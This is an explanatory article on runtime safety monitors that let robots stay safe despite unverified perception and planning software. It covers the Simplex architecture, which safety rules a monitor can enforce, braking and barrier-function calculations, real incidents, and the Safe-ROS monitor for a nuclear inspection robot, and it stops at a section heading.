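# Runtime monitors that keep robots safe when perception and planning are unverified

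## Robot software and the role of a safety monitor

A mobile robot depends on a chain of programs that turn sensor readings into motion. Some interpret the readings (perception) and others choose where to go and how (planning). Nobody has proved most of these programs correct. A runtime monitor is a small extra component that checks the robot's state or next command against a safety rule while the robot is working, and intervenes when the check fails. Because the monitor is small, engineers can use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software, to prove that the rule holds even when the larger programs misbehave. Control engineers call this approach run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists uses in road vehicles, walking robots, manipulator arms, aircraft and spacecraft.

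### From laser scan to wheels

A wheeled robot crossing a warehouse might have a laser scanner at the front. The scanner sweeps a beam around the room and returns a list of distances, one for each direction. A localisation program works out the robot's position by comparing these distances with a stored map and with odometry, the robot's running estimate of its own movement. *AutOTranS* (2018) describes a transport robot that also grasps objects and uses Monte Carlo localisation, a common method that scatters many guesses about the robot's position and keeps those that fit the scan best.

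The same scan feeds a cost map, a grid laid over the floor with cells usually five centimetres wide. As *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (Macenski, Moore and colleagues, 2023) explains, the software traces a straight line through the grid from the sensor for each reading, marks the cells along the line as free and marks the last cell as occupied. Every cell holds a number from 0 to 255, where 254 means occupied and 255 means unknown. Cells near an obstacle get a cost that falls with distance, so the lowest-cost route keeps clear of the walls.

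The planner searches the grid for that route. In Nav2, the main navigation package for the Robot Operating System (ROS 2), the planner that was the default in 2023 typically takes 15 to 175 milliseconds. Another program, which Nav2 calls the controller, turns the route into velocity commands, each with a forward speed and a turning rate. One such controller, DWB, samples pairs of speeds and turning rates that the robot could reach from its current motion, projects each pair forward as an arc, and scores the arcs on criteria such as progress along the path and distance from obstacles. It sends the command for the best arc to the motor controller in the robot's base, which drives the wheels, and the cycle repeats. *OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes a self-driving research vehicle that uses the same sequence of cost map, planner and DWB controller, so the sequence is not limited to warehouse robots.

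These programs run separately and exchange messages through middleware, here ROS 2. Velocity commands travel on a named channel, or topic, conventionally called cmd_vel. The motor controller acts on the commands that arrive there, and by default any program on the robot can publish to this topic.

### Why most of the chain is unverified

Robot software can remain unverified even when its developers test it carefully. Macenski and colleagues, who maintain Nav2, report that unit tests cover 90 per cent of it. But a test checks particular inputs, and a robot in a busy building meets inputs that no one tried. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) judge that testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly.

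The way navigation controllers work makes it hard to prove them safe. One of Nav2's newer controllers generates a thousand random variations of its previous plan fifty times a second and blends them according to their scores. Another, the Timed Elastic Band, weighs distance from obstacles against other criteria. Macenski and colleagues state that this kind of optimisation offers no guarantees, so the robot may pass close to obstacles if the weight on distance is too low. DWB has many interacting weights, which many users never tune, and a bad setting can cause what the maintainers call "extremely suboptimal behaviors". A proof for one robot's settings would not apply to a robot with different settings.

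Perception is even harder to verify, because it is unclear what to prove. No formula defines "obstacle" in terms of laser returns or pixels, and some cost maps use output from machine-learned detectors. The standard laser layer also treats each reading as correct, so if the beam passes through a pane of glass, the map shows free floor there.

*Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) calls formal verification of all control software "often impractical". For some components it is impossible. The computer scientist Lui Sha gives the example of a surgical patient who controls a morphine pump by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump still has to be safe. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) treats complex software the same way, as something to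 use without trusting it.

### Monitor, gate and fallback

Engineers add protection at the end of the chain instead of proving the whole chain correct. The monitor reads the proposed command and the high-level state, and checks whether the command is acceptable. The high-level state consists of a few processed quantities, such as position, speed and the distance to the nearest object. All commands to the motors pass through the gate. When the monitor rejects a command, the gate substitutes the fallback, a trusted action such as braking. One program often serves as monitor, gate and fallback. Hobbs and colleagues describe the whole mechanism as a function that takes the state and the desired command and returns the actual command. The function aims first to keep the state within the safety constraints and, subject to that, to change the command as little as possible.

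Nav2 includes an everyday safety monitor that comes without a proof. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* describes a program that reads the laser points directly, without going through the cost map or the planners. In the example in *Using Collision Monitor*, the robot stops when four or more points fall inside a box that reaches 40 centimetres forward from the reference point of its base. A larger box, reaching 60 centimetres, cuts the speed to 30 per cent. According to the instructions, this program must be the last one before the motors, because a command published directly to cmd_vel would bypass it.

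The monitor's timing matters as much as its position in the chain. If the sensor stops sending data, the Collision Monitor waits two seconds by default before stopping the robot. A robot moving at one metre per second covers two metres in that time, five times the length of the stop box. The sample configuration in the same guide shortens the limit for the laser to 0.2 seconds. Nav2's documentation states that the program offers no hard real-time safety certification. The monitor is a sensible precaution, but it would need explicit limits on speed, delay and braking distance to guarantee safety.

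Some monitors only report what they detect. The package described in Nav2's *Collision Monitor* also contains a Collision Detector, which performs a similar check but publishes a message instead of changing the robot's velocity. This is enough for logging, or when someone is watching and has time to act.

An incident recounted by Hobbs and colleagues shows why this choice matters. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The pilot did not respond to the cockpit warnings, first "altitude" and then a command to pull up, or to three radio calls from the instructor in another aircraft. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

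A system that takes control can also do harm. The designers of this one ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch it off after a single false pull-up.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea of having a simple, trusted controller supervise a complex one goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Sha and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. The original concern was industrial software rather than robots. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) begins with companies that were afraid to update the software in their factories. In one anecdote, a plant rejected an improvement that had already worked in a pilot, because the last attempt to change the code had stopped production.

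The usual protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. This fails for upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote the new. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system goes down. Simplex instead allows controllers that compute different outputs, provided each meets the same safety requirements. A trusted "safety unit" handles all communication between the new software and the rest of the system. It can run at a higher priority, so a runaway program cannot take all the processor time from the safety unit. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a computer keeps balanced upright. They invited audiences to insert any bug into the running control software, and report that the changes could improve the balancing but never degrade it.

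In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues addressed the control questions and applied the design to a vapour-deposition process used to make computer chips. Sha published the general argument in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis supervised by Sha, summarises the design as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

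There is a quantitative case for the design too. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, models the chance that a program runs for a time t without failing as

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the program's complexity, E the effort spent on it and k a constant. Consider a component that fails once in ten years on average. By this formula it has a 22 per cent chance of lasting fifteen years. Three such components under majority vote do worse, at about 13 per cent, since by then two of the three have probably failed. Pair the single component with a backup one tenth as complex, developed with the same effort, and the chance that at least one still works is 89 per cent. The figures rest on a postulated formula, on failures that are independent of one another and on a switch that never fails, so they illustrate the argument without proving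 it. The last condition is also the one that later work on monitors has had to earn.

Sha bases the decision to switch controllers on whether the simple controller could still recover after the robot carries out the complex controller's command. This is easier to determine than whether the command is correct, which often nobody can tell. If recovery is in doubt, the gate rejects the command. Otherwise it accepts the command, even though it may be incorrect. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose elaborate flight-control software should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, derived from the older and well-understood Boeing 747, can stabilise.

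### The form of the guarantee

Sha explains the logic with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. A small verified layer lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, whatever the fast program is.

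For a robot the reasoning proceeds one control step at a time. Let S be the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep the robot safe from then on. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it lies outside S. Now suppose that the robot starts in S. At each step the monitor uses a physical model to predict where the proposed command would take the robot before the next check. If the robot would stay safe on the way and end up in S, the gate forwards the command. If not, the gate applies the fallback, which keeps the robot in S by the definition of that set. Write G(x, u) for the command that the gate lets through in state x when the planner proposes u, and F for the physical model that gives the next state. What has to be proved is then

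for every x in S and every u, F(x, G(x, u)) is in S.

A condition of this kind, true at the start and preserved by every step, is an invariant.

Because the proof holds for every u, it covers an unpredictable planner. It assigns no probabilities to the planner's mistakes and doesn't assume good intentions. The planner may output anything at any moment, including the worst possible command, and the proof applies equally whether the cause is a software bug, an erratic neural network or a saboteur. Some proofs also assume that commands lie in a known range, which a gate can enforce by clipping them. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can replace the planner without repeating the proof. However, the proof covers only safety. A planner that produces only useless commands may leave the robot safe but motionless, and reaching the goal is one of several things a monitor can't enforce.

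The monitor therefore guarantees that the safety property always holds, whatever the untrusted components output, provided that the state estimate is accurate to within a stated error, the monitor runs on time, the robot moves as the physical model predicts, and every command passes through a working gate. The trusted base is everything that must work for this guarantee to hold.

The safety guarantee usually depends on more than the monitor. A monitor that reads a position estimate relies on the localisation program that produced it, so perception errors can make the robot unsafe even when the proof is correct. Middleware can delay or lose a message. The physical model can also go out of date. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical fault may change how a machine moves, and that a Simplex design made for the healthy machine may then stop working. The untrusted software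 must also be unable to interfere with the trusted part, for example by overwriting its memory or delaying its execution, and Sha lists protection against both among the properties to verify.

Designers can check some of these assumptions during operation, for instance by watching for components that have stopped sending regular signals or for readings outside a plausible range. The F-16 system needs such checks because a faulty navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and fly it into the ground while trying to pull up.

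### Three formal methods

Model checking automatically explores all the behaviours of a program or model, and either confirms that a property holds or produces a run that violates it. One team in the survey by Luckcuck and colleagues used the model checker SPIN on the message-passing library of a humanoid robot.

In theorem proving, people write a proof in a formal logic, usually with help from software, and a theorem prover checks every step. The method can handle infinitely many states, including continuous motion, but it tends to require expert labour. The survey's examples include a proof about a ground robot's navigation, done in the prover KeYmaera.

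A system's reachable set is all the states it could enter within a given time under a given range of commands. Reachability analysis computes this set or a larger one that is certain to contain it. If the computed set contains no unsafe state, no command in that range can cause a violation in that time. Researchers have applied the method to two self-driving vehicles facing a wrong-way driver on a three-lane road.

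## Which safety properties a monitor can enforce

There are many sensible safety rules that no monitor can enforce. Computer scientists first worked out these limits for ordinary software. Their results carry over to robots with one large change, because a moving robot can't stop instantly the way a program can stop between two instructions.

### Monitors that halt a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch a program's steps one at a time and terminate the program just before a forbidden step. Firewalls and many operating system access controls work this way. One of the paper's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. After a read, the monitor terminates the program if it tries to send a message.

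Schneider derives the limits of these monitors from how they work. A monitor observes only the current run, so the rule has to judge each run on its own. It can't observe future steps either, so it can't allow a violation on the chance that a later step will correct it. It also has to act at some point, so a run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these requirements are safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens and whose violations occur at a definite moment. "The program eventually answers every request" is a liveness property, not a safety property, because after any finite wait the answer could still come. A ban on leaking secrets isn't a safety property either, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output in other runs, which the monitor never observes.

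A monitor that works by halting the program cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment, but halting the program doesn't prevent the violation, since time keeps passing while the user waits. If the limit were set in program steps instead of seconds, halting would stop the count and the monitor could enforce the rule.

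*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this exception into a general test. It separates events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation is caused by an event it can prevent. A rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure passes the test, because breaking it requires a login, which the monitor can refuse. A rule that the system must deliver an item within three time units of a request does not pass, because a clock tick breaks it.

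A monitor can prevent a robot's motor command, but it can only observe the robot's position a tenth of a second later, just as it can only observe the clock.

### Monitors that suppress and insert actions

A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce more rules. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study edit automata, monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while the program carries on as if they had taken effect, then release them all once the series becomes acceptable. Databases handle transactions similarly. By holding back actions, a monitor can enforce the rule that any program that acts must eventually carry out an audit. A monitor that only halts programs can't enforce this rule, because it is a liveness property.

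The result is limited because the monitor withholds all actions until the program performs the audit, but does not make the program perform it. If the audit never happens, the monitor releases no actions, and the rule has to count a run with no actions as compliant.

The technique also works only if actions can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't hold back an email and still see how the program handles the reply. Similarly, a monitor can't hold back a robot's movements until it has seen and approved the whole trip. Ligatti and colleagues add that some actions have a different effect if they happen later. This is true of nearly every motor command, since a left turn delayed by two seconds starts from a different place.

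Robots can still use substitution, in which the gate blocks the planner's command and sends the fallback instead. Schneider saw no material difference between replacing a forbidden step and terminating the program. The difference matters for a robot because there may be no harmless way to halt. Cutting power to a drone's motors stops the planner from controlling it but also makes the drone fall.

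### Acting before the violation

Let C be the safe set, the states in which the robot is not breaking the rule at that moment. A monitor that waits for the robot to leave C will usually act too late. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is still in C, but no command can prevent the crash.

The monitor therefore has to guard the recoverable set S, which lies inside C. It can enforce the property if three conditions hold:

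- the robot starts in S;
- the monitor can detect, from the high-level state, that the next command might take the robot out of S before the next check;
- the fallback takes effect soon enough to keep the robot in S.

The second condition has to account for errors in the state estimate. If the position estimate may be off by ten centimetres, the monitor can allow the command only if it is acceptable from every position within ten centimetres of the estimate.

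The size of S depends on the fallback. A robot that can swerve as well as brake can recover from more states than one that can only brake. The set of all states from which some choice of commands could keep the robot safe is called the viability kernel, and it is rarely practical to compute for a complex machine. Engineers can instead work out a cautious formula for a smaller set in advance. Or the monitor can simulate the fallback at every step, starting from the state the proposed command would lead to, and check that the robot ends up somewhere known to be safe.

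For a ground robot, the safe end state is usually standing still. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so it might circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft might enter a safe orbit. Simulation handles changing surroundings better than a fixed formula, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise. If the program that searches for an escape route fails, the robot can follow the last route that passed the check.

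### A braking rule with numbers

Suppose a robot is driving at speed v straight towards a stationary obstacle that is a distance d away. The monitor checks every T seconds. The planner can accelerate the robot by at most a, and the brakes can slow it by at least b. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the recoverable set consists of the states where d ≥ v²/(2b).

In the worst case the robot accelerates at the full rate until the next check. It then covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aT, from which it still has to stop. The gate should therefore forward the planner's command only if

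d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

If this condition holds, the robot will still have room to stop at the next check; otherwise, it brakes. Braking reduces the remaining distance and the stopping distance by the same amount, so a robot that was in S stays in S. A complete proof also has to cover every instant between checks, which takes reasoning about differential equations, as in the proof for the waypoint-following ground robot described below.

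If v = 1 m/s, T = 0.1 s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², the three terms are 0.1, 0.005 and 0.3025 metres, which add up to about 0.41 metres. Stopping from 1 m/s accounts for 0.25 metres of this. The other 0.16 metres are needed because the planner stays in control for another tenth of a second.

If the measured distance may be 0.1 metres too long, the monitor has to require 0.51 metres. If the monitor may also miss one cycle, 0.2 seconds can pass between checks. The formula then gives 0.2 + 0.02 + 0.36 = 0.58 metres, or 0.68 with the measurement error. The designer has to build this margin in from the start, since the monitor can't tell in advance which cycle it will miss. A wet floor that halves the braking power raises the figure further:

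| What the rule allows for | Minimum measured distance |
|---|---|
| Exact measurement, every check on time | 0.41 m |
| Distance error of 0.1 m | 0.51 m |
| The same error and one missed check | 0.68 m |
| The same error, one missed check and half the braking power | 1.04 m |

The cautious version uses the same formula and proof as the ideal one but needs two and a half times the distance. In a narrow corridor, a robot following the cautious rule might hardly be able to move at 1 m/s. Slowing down helps a great deal because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 0.3 m/s, the ideal distance falls to less than 8 centimetres.

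The monitor can also be less strict if it takes the planner's actual command into account. The formula above assumes the planner will accelerate as hard as it can. If the planner proposes a steady speed and the motors can be trusted to hold it, the monitor can set a to zero, which reduces the ideal distance from 0.41 to 0.35 metres.

### Control barrier functions

The braking rule doesn't intervene until the last moment, then brakes fully, which passengers may find unpleasant. A robot near the boundary may also switch rapidly between planner and fallback. One remedy is to keep the fallback in control until the robot is well clear of the boundary. The theorem for the surveillance drone, described later, covers the timing of these switches. Control barrier functions avoid the abrupt switch by limiting the planner's command gradually.

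The designer chooses a function h(x) of the state that is zero or positive inside the set to be protected and negative outside. For the braking robot, a suitable choice is

h = d − v²/(2b),

the distance left over after an emergency stop. The monitor then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. The inequality limits how fast the robot may use up its margin. With plenty of margin left, h may fall quickly. When h reaches zero it may not fall at all, so the robot can't leave the set.

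The robot's motion often has the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f describes how the state changes without a command and g describes the command's effect. The condition then becomes

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

This is a linear inequality in the command u. Among the commands that satisfy it, the monitor picks the one closest to the planner's. Standard software can solve this small optimisation problem quickly.

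For the robot above, with b = 2 m/s², γ = 2 per second and a speed of 1 m/s, the condition is u ≤ 4h − 2, where u is the acceleration. One metre from the obstacle, the robot may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². At 0.75 metres it may hold its speed but not increase it. At 0.5 metres it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 0.25 metres at the full 2 m/s². The monitor intervenes earlier than the braking rule would, but more gently. A larger γ makes it intervene later and more sharply.

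The method works only if the motors can always deliver a command that satisfies the inequality. Here they can, because full braking keeps h constant. Setting h = d would not work, because the rate of change of d is −v, which does not contain the command, so the inequality would not limit what the planner may do now. Hobbs and colleagues say the key challenge of the method is finding a large set with a workable h. The inequality also has to hold at every instant, so a monitor that runs ten times a second needs an extra margin for the time between checks, as the braking rule does.

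### Rules that a monitor can enforce

The braking rule enforces separation from a stationary obstacle. For a moving obstacle, the designer also has to assume a maximum speed. With the ideal figures above, the robot takes up to 0.65 seconds to stop, including the 0.1 seconds before the next check. A person walking towards it at 1 m/s covers 0.65 metres in that time, so the minimum distance rises from 0.41 to 1.06 metres. The monitor can ensure that the robot stops before any contact, but it can't prevent the person from walking into the stopped robot.

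Speed limits are easier to enforce. The gate blocks any command that could take the robot over the limit before the next check. On a slope, gravity also accelerates the robot, so the guarantee depends on brakes strong enough to keep it under the limit. If the limit applies only in a marked zone, the robot has to start slowing down before it enters.

A geofence is a virtual boundary that a robot must not cross. A ground robot can treat it as a wall, while an aircraft needs room to turn and an allowance for wind. Some monitors react only after the vehicle crosses a line, so their designers often place that line inside the real boundary to give the fallback time to work.

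For a battery reserve, the remaining charge has to cover the trip to a safe place, plus whatever the robot may use before the next check. The guarantee therefore depends on the weather. A drone that flies at 10 m/s and is 900 metres from home needs 90 seconds to return in still air, but 180 seconds against a headwind of 5 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues apply the same idea to a spacecraft manoeuvring near another, treating fuel as part of the state and choosing orbits around the other craft as the end state. In their model, staying in such an orbit takes no fuel, so a spacecraft that reaches one with fuel left can't run out.

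Rules that forbid two modes from running at once are the closest to Schneider's software rules. A lift, for instance, has an interlock that keeps the doors shut while it moves. The monitor can enforce such a rule because each mode starts with a command that the gate can block. On a robot, the gate may also have to wait for a physical change, such as the base stopping completely, before it lets the arm move.

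Schneider showed that two halting monitors can run together and enforce both rules, since a halted program breaks neither. Robot fallbacks can work against each other, so they can need exclusion rules of their own. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to cross a geofence. A system that deals with the most urgent threat first may avoid the ground by crossing the geofence.

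In *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees* (2021), Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer prove that the fallbacks of an unmanned aircraft never trigger together. Their simplified example has three fallbacks: braking during take-off, opening a parachute in flight, and climbing for another landing attempt. The designer writes the monitor's rules in the specification language Lola and adds the assumptions and the properties to prove. An automatic solver then checks, by induction over time, that the properties follow from the rules and assumptions. The proof that the parachute and the climb never trigger together depends on the assumption that the aircraft lands only inside the geofence. A second property, that the parachute opens only above 100 metres, needs no assumptions.

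The method found safety-critical errors in specifications based on interviews with aviation experts, so even a short list of monitor rules can be wrong. It also proves only the properties the designer specifies. In the simplified example, the rules satisfy both properties, but an aircraft that crosses the geofence at 60 metres in normal flight triggers none of the three fallbacks, because it is too low for the parachute and is neither taking off nor landing.

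### Rules that a monitor cannot enforce

A monitor can't make a robot reach its goal. Without a deadline, reaching the goal is a liveness property, so no finite delay violates it. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, but the violation then comes from time passing, which the monitor can't prevent. The monitor can guarantee that the robot meets the deadline only if its fallback can finish the journey on time by itself. Such a fallback is a trusted planner, which the designers were trying to do without.

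A monitor also cannot keep a robot away from an object that is missing from the state it receives. Suppose a corridor is clear on Monday and has a glass door across it on Tuesday, but the laser readings are the same on both days. The monitor receives the same state and command each day, so if it lets the robot through on Monday, it will also let the robot hit the door on Tuesday. A stricter rule, such as "never enter space that the sensors have not confirmed to be free", helps with blind corners but not with glass, which the laser misses. Only a sensor that detects glass or a map that includes the door would help.

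"Cause no harm" is harder still to enforce, because it doesn't define a set of states. Whether an action harms someone can depend on facts that no robot measures, such as a person's health. It can also depend on what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. In that case, a monitor can't judge from a single run whether the robot obeyed the rule, just as it can't for the ban on leaking secrets.

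Engineers replace a broad rule such as "do no harm" with specific rules that they can check. The designers of the F-16's ground-collision system made "do no harm" their first priority and spelled it out as a list. For example, the system must not take over during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. A monitor can enforce each item on such a list, but people must judge whether the list covers every way of doing harm, because no proof about the monitor can settle that.

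### When the fallback causes the harm

All of this assumes the fallback is safe. For vehicles, the fallback is usually to stop, or to pull over and stop. A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that such a fallback can be unsafe.

That evening a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, who landed in the next lane, in the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise hired a law firm and an engineering consultancy to investigate. The law firm left the assessment of vehicle safety to engineers in its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from both investigations. The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over them with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it began to move again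 and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The taxi was carrying out its fallback. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either kept the car in place or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on the type of impact. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. Cruise told regulators that the car should have stayed in place, and that updated software would have kept it there.

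The car was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. Pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software had lost track of the pedestrian. The car's own body partly blocked its laser sensors' view of the impact. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. The car stopped early because the software treated a slipping wheel as a fault. A proof that the car avoids every pedestrian it is tracking could have held during the whole manoeuvre, because the software was not tracking this one.

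Staying put is not always safe either, and regulators had already been investigating Cruise's cars for braking too hard and for getting stuck in traffic. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing summary from the US road safety agency, states that both can increase the risk of a crash. The evidence is stronger for hard braking, where the agency found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten reported crashes. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. None of the stuck-car incidents it reviewed led to a crash or an injury, and it judged that the risk depended heavily on where the car had stopped.

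A vehicle needs more than one fallback, and the monitor has to check that the chosen one is safe in the current state. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it knows where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath. If the software can't establish that, the car should wait briefly for remote staff. After a Cruise car's collision in San Francisco, remote staff connected to it within five seconds, but it was already pulling over.

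## A nuclear inspection robot: the Safe-ROS stop rule

The simplest fallback for a ground robot is to stop. Safe-ROS, a monitor developed at the University of Manchester for robots that inspect nuclear sites, does only this. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a small safety program to a four-wheeled robot. Its only rule is to stop the robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. The researchers checked one part of the program with a model checker and used an automatic verifier to prove a model of another part correct. The rule is simple enough to trace from an English sentence to the movement of the wheels, so it is easy to see which steps the proofs cover.

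In *Nuclear Inspection Case Study*, Taylor and Benjumea describe a robot that has to photograph particular places in a room containing radioactive material, so that people spend less time near the radiation. The UK has plenty of such work because it plans to decommission 17 old nuclear sites. One of them, Sellafield, accounts for about 85 per cent of the country's nuclear waste.

### Safety instrumented functions

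Nuclear engineers would call this program a safety instrumented function, a term the chemical, oil and gas industries also use. It means a part of a safety system that takes a specific action under specific conditions to prevent or limit a hazardous event. Examples include a sensor that shuts a valve when the pressure gets too high, and a robot's monitor together with its fallback.

Before a robot can work on a UK nuclear site, the operator has to present a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the activity is safe enough. Anderson and Dennis (2023) drafted one for an imaginary robot boat that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*. The operator identifies the hazards, such as hitting the pond wall, and reduces each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". A safety function that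 reduces a risk has to behave as specified and meet a numerical claim about how often it may fail. Someone independent then has to check the final software on the hardware that will run it.

Anderson and Dennis offer two ways to prevent a collision. One is a ring of cat's whiskers around the boat. A whisker that touches something presses a microswitch, which opens a relay and cuts power to the propellers. This is crude because the boat can't steer away, but the device is simple enough that engineers can predict its behaviour and estimate its failure rate. The other is a program that uses a set of rules to choose actions and could steer around the obstacle. It would take input from a camera and an independent distance sensor, and a warning from either would trigger it. Anderson and Dennis were reasonably certain that operators could already use the whiskers. The program would have to wait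 for better tools, since the existing ones are academic software that depends on Java.

Safe-ROS is an early version of the program. It applies rules, but like the whiskers, it can only stop the robot. For nuclear robots, *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends limiting safety claims to the autonomous parts of the system and building on proven technology. The formal claims for Safe-ROS are narrower still, covering the safety program but not the navigation software.

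### From the laser to the wheels

The robot is an AgileX Scout Mini, a small research vehicle. It runs the original ROS and navigates with move_base, which works much like the warehouse robot's software described earlier. The difference is that another program first flattens the laser scanner's 3D readings into a 2D scan. Benjumea and colleagues treat the navigation software as untrusted because sensor noise or a localisation error can lead to an unsafe command.

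The safety program works in four steps:

1. A Java program outside ROS receives each two-dimensional scan and finds the shortest distance in it.
2. If that distance is below 0.05 metres, the Java program adds the entry too_close to a list of beliefs.
3. The agent, a program with a single plan, reacts to too_close by sending a stop message and adding the entry stopped to the list.
4. The gate, a Python program between move_base and the motors, replaces velocity commands with zero after a stop message. At other times it forwards them unchanged.

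The team wrote the agent in Gwendolen, a language for programs that choose actions by applying explicit plans to their current beliefs and goals. A belief here is only an entry in a list. The entry too_close, for example, contains no distance or direction, and it can be in the list even when nothing is near the robot. The team chose Gwendolen mainly because it comes with a model checker.

*Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher, 2022) presents monitors for a simulated nuclear inspection rover. They detect failures but have no gate, and leave the response to other software.

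### From an English sentence to a formula

The rule in English is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. To turn this into logic, the team used the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which translates sentences with a fixed pattern into formulas. The pattern has slots for the scope, the condition, the component, the timing and the required response. The team's sentence was "whenever too_close agilex_agent shall eventually satisfy stopped", where agilex_agent is the name of the agent. FRET translated it as

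G(too_close → F stopped).

G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". The formula requires that whenever too_close is true, stopped is true at that moment or later.

The English rule had "immediately" where the formula has "eventually". FRET can express deadlines, but the model checker the team planned to use can't, so they accepted "eventually" as an approximation. "Eventually" is also FRET's default timing. The team's poster, *Towards Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Robots* (Benjumea, Dennis and Farrell, 2025), has the same formula, but its English rule includes no timing.

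This substitution turns a safety property into a liveness property, which no finite delay can violate. The original rule was for avoiding collisions, but a robot that hits a barrel, pushes it across the room and stops an hour later satisfies the verified formula.

The model checker also needed the formula in terms of the agent's beliefs:

always (the agent believes too_close → eventually the agent believes stopped).

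This belief-based property doesn't mention obstacles or wheels. The agent adds `stopped` to its list of beliefs right after sending the stop message, without reading the robot's speed. If the message gets lost, the agent still believes the robot has stopped.

It makes sense to state the property in terms of the agent's beliefs, because an agent can only act on the information it has. Its decisions can then be checked separately from the quality of its sensors. But other evidence has to show that the beliefs match the actual conditions in the room.

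### Model-checking the agent

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker for programs like this agent. It extends Java PathFinder, which runs a program in a modified virtual machine and explores every possible execution. AJPF therefore checks the agent's actual code, whereas many model checkers require a separate, simplified model that may differ from the program.

The agent reacts to its surroundings, however, and AJPF can't supply a laser scanner, so the team replaced the Java program that handles the scans with a verification environment. This environment generates beliefs at random, and AJPF tried all the possibilities. The comparison with 0.05 metres is in the original Java program, so the proof doesn't depend on that number. If a programmer typed 0.005 by mistake, AJPF would still report success.

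A more serious problem is that the verification environment shown in the paper adds stopped at random but never adds too_close. The paper labels the listing a snippet, so the full version may include too_close. If it doesn't, the agent never believes that it is too close, the formula is true only because its condition never arises, and even an agent with no plan would pass. Adding too_close would take one more random choice, and the agent should then pass because its only plan ends by adding stopped.

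A second weakness would remain because the agent's code never removes the belief "stopped" from the list. After the first stop, the belief stays there even if the robot is driving again, so the formula is true from then on whatever the agent does. The check therefore tests only the agent's response to its first obstacle. For the check to test later responses, the agent would have to drop the belief when the robot moves off, and it would need to know the robot's speed to do that.

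### Proving the gate in Dafny

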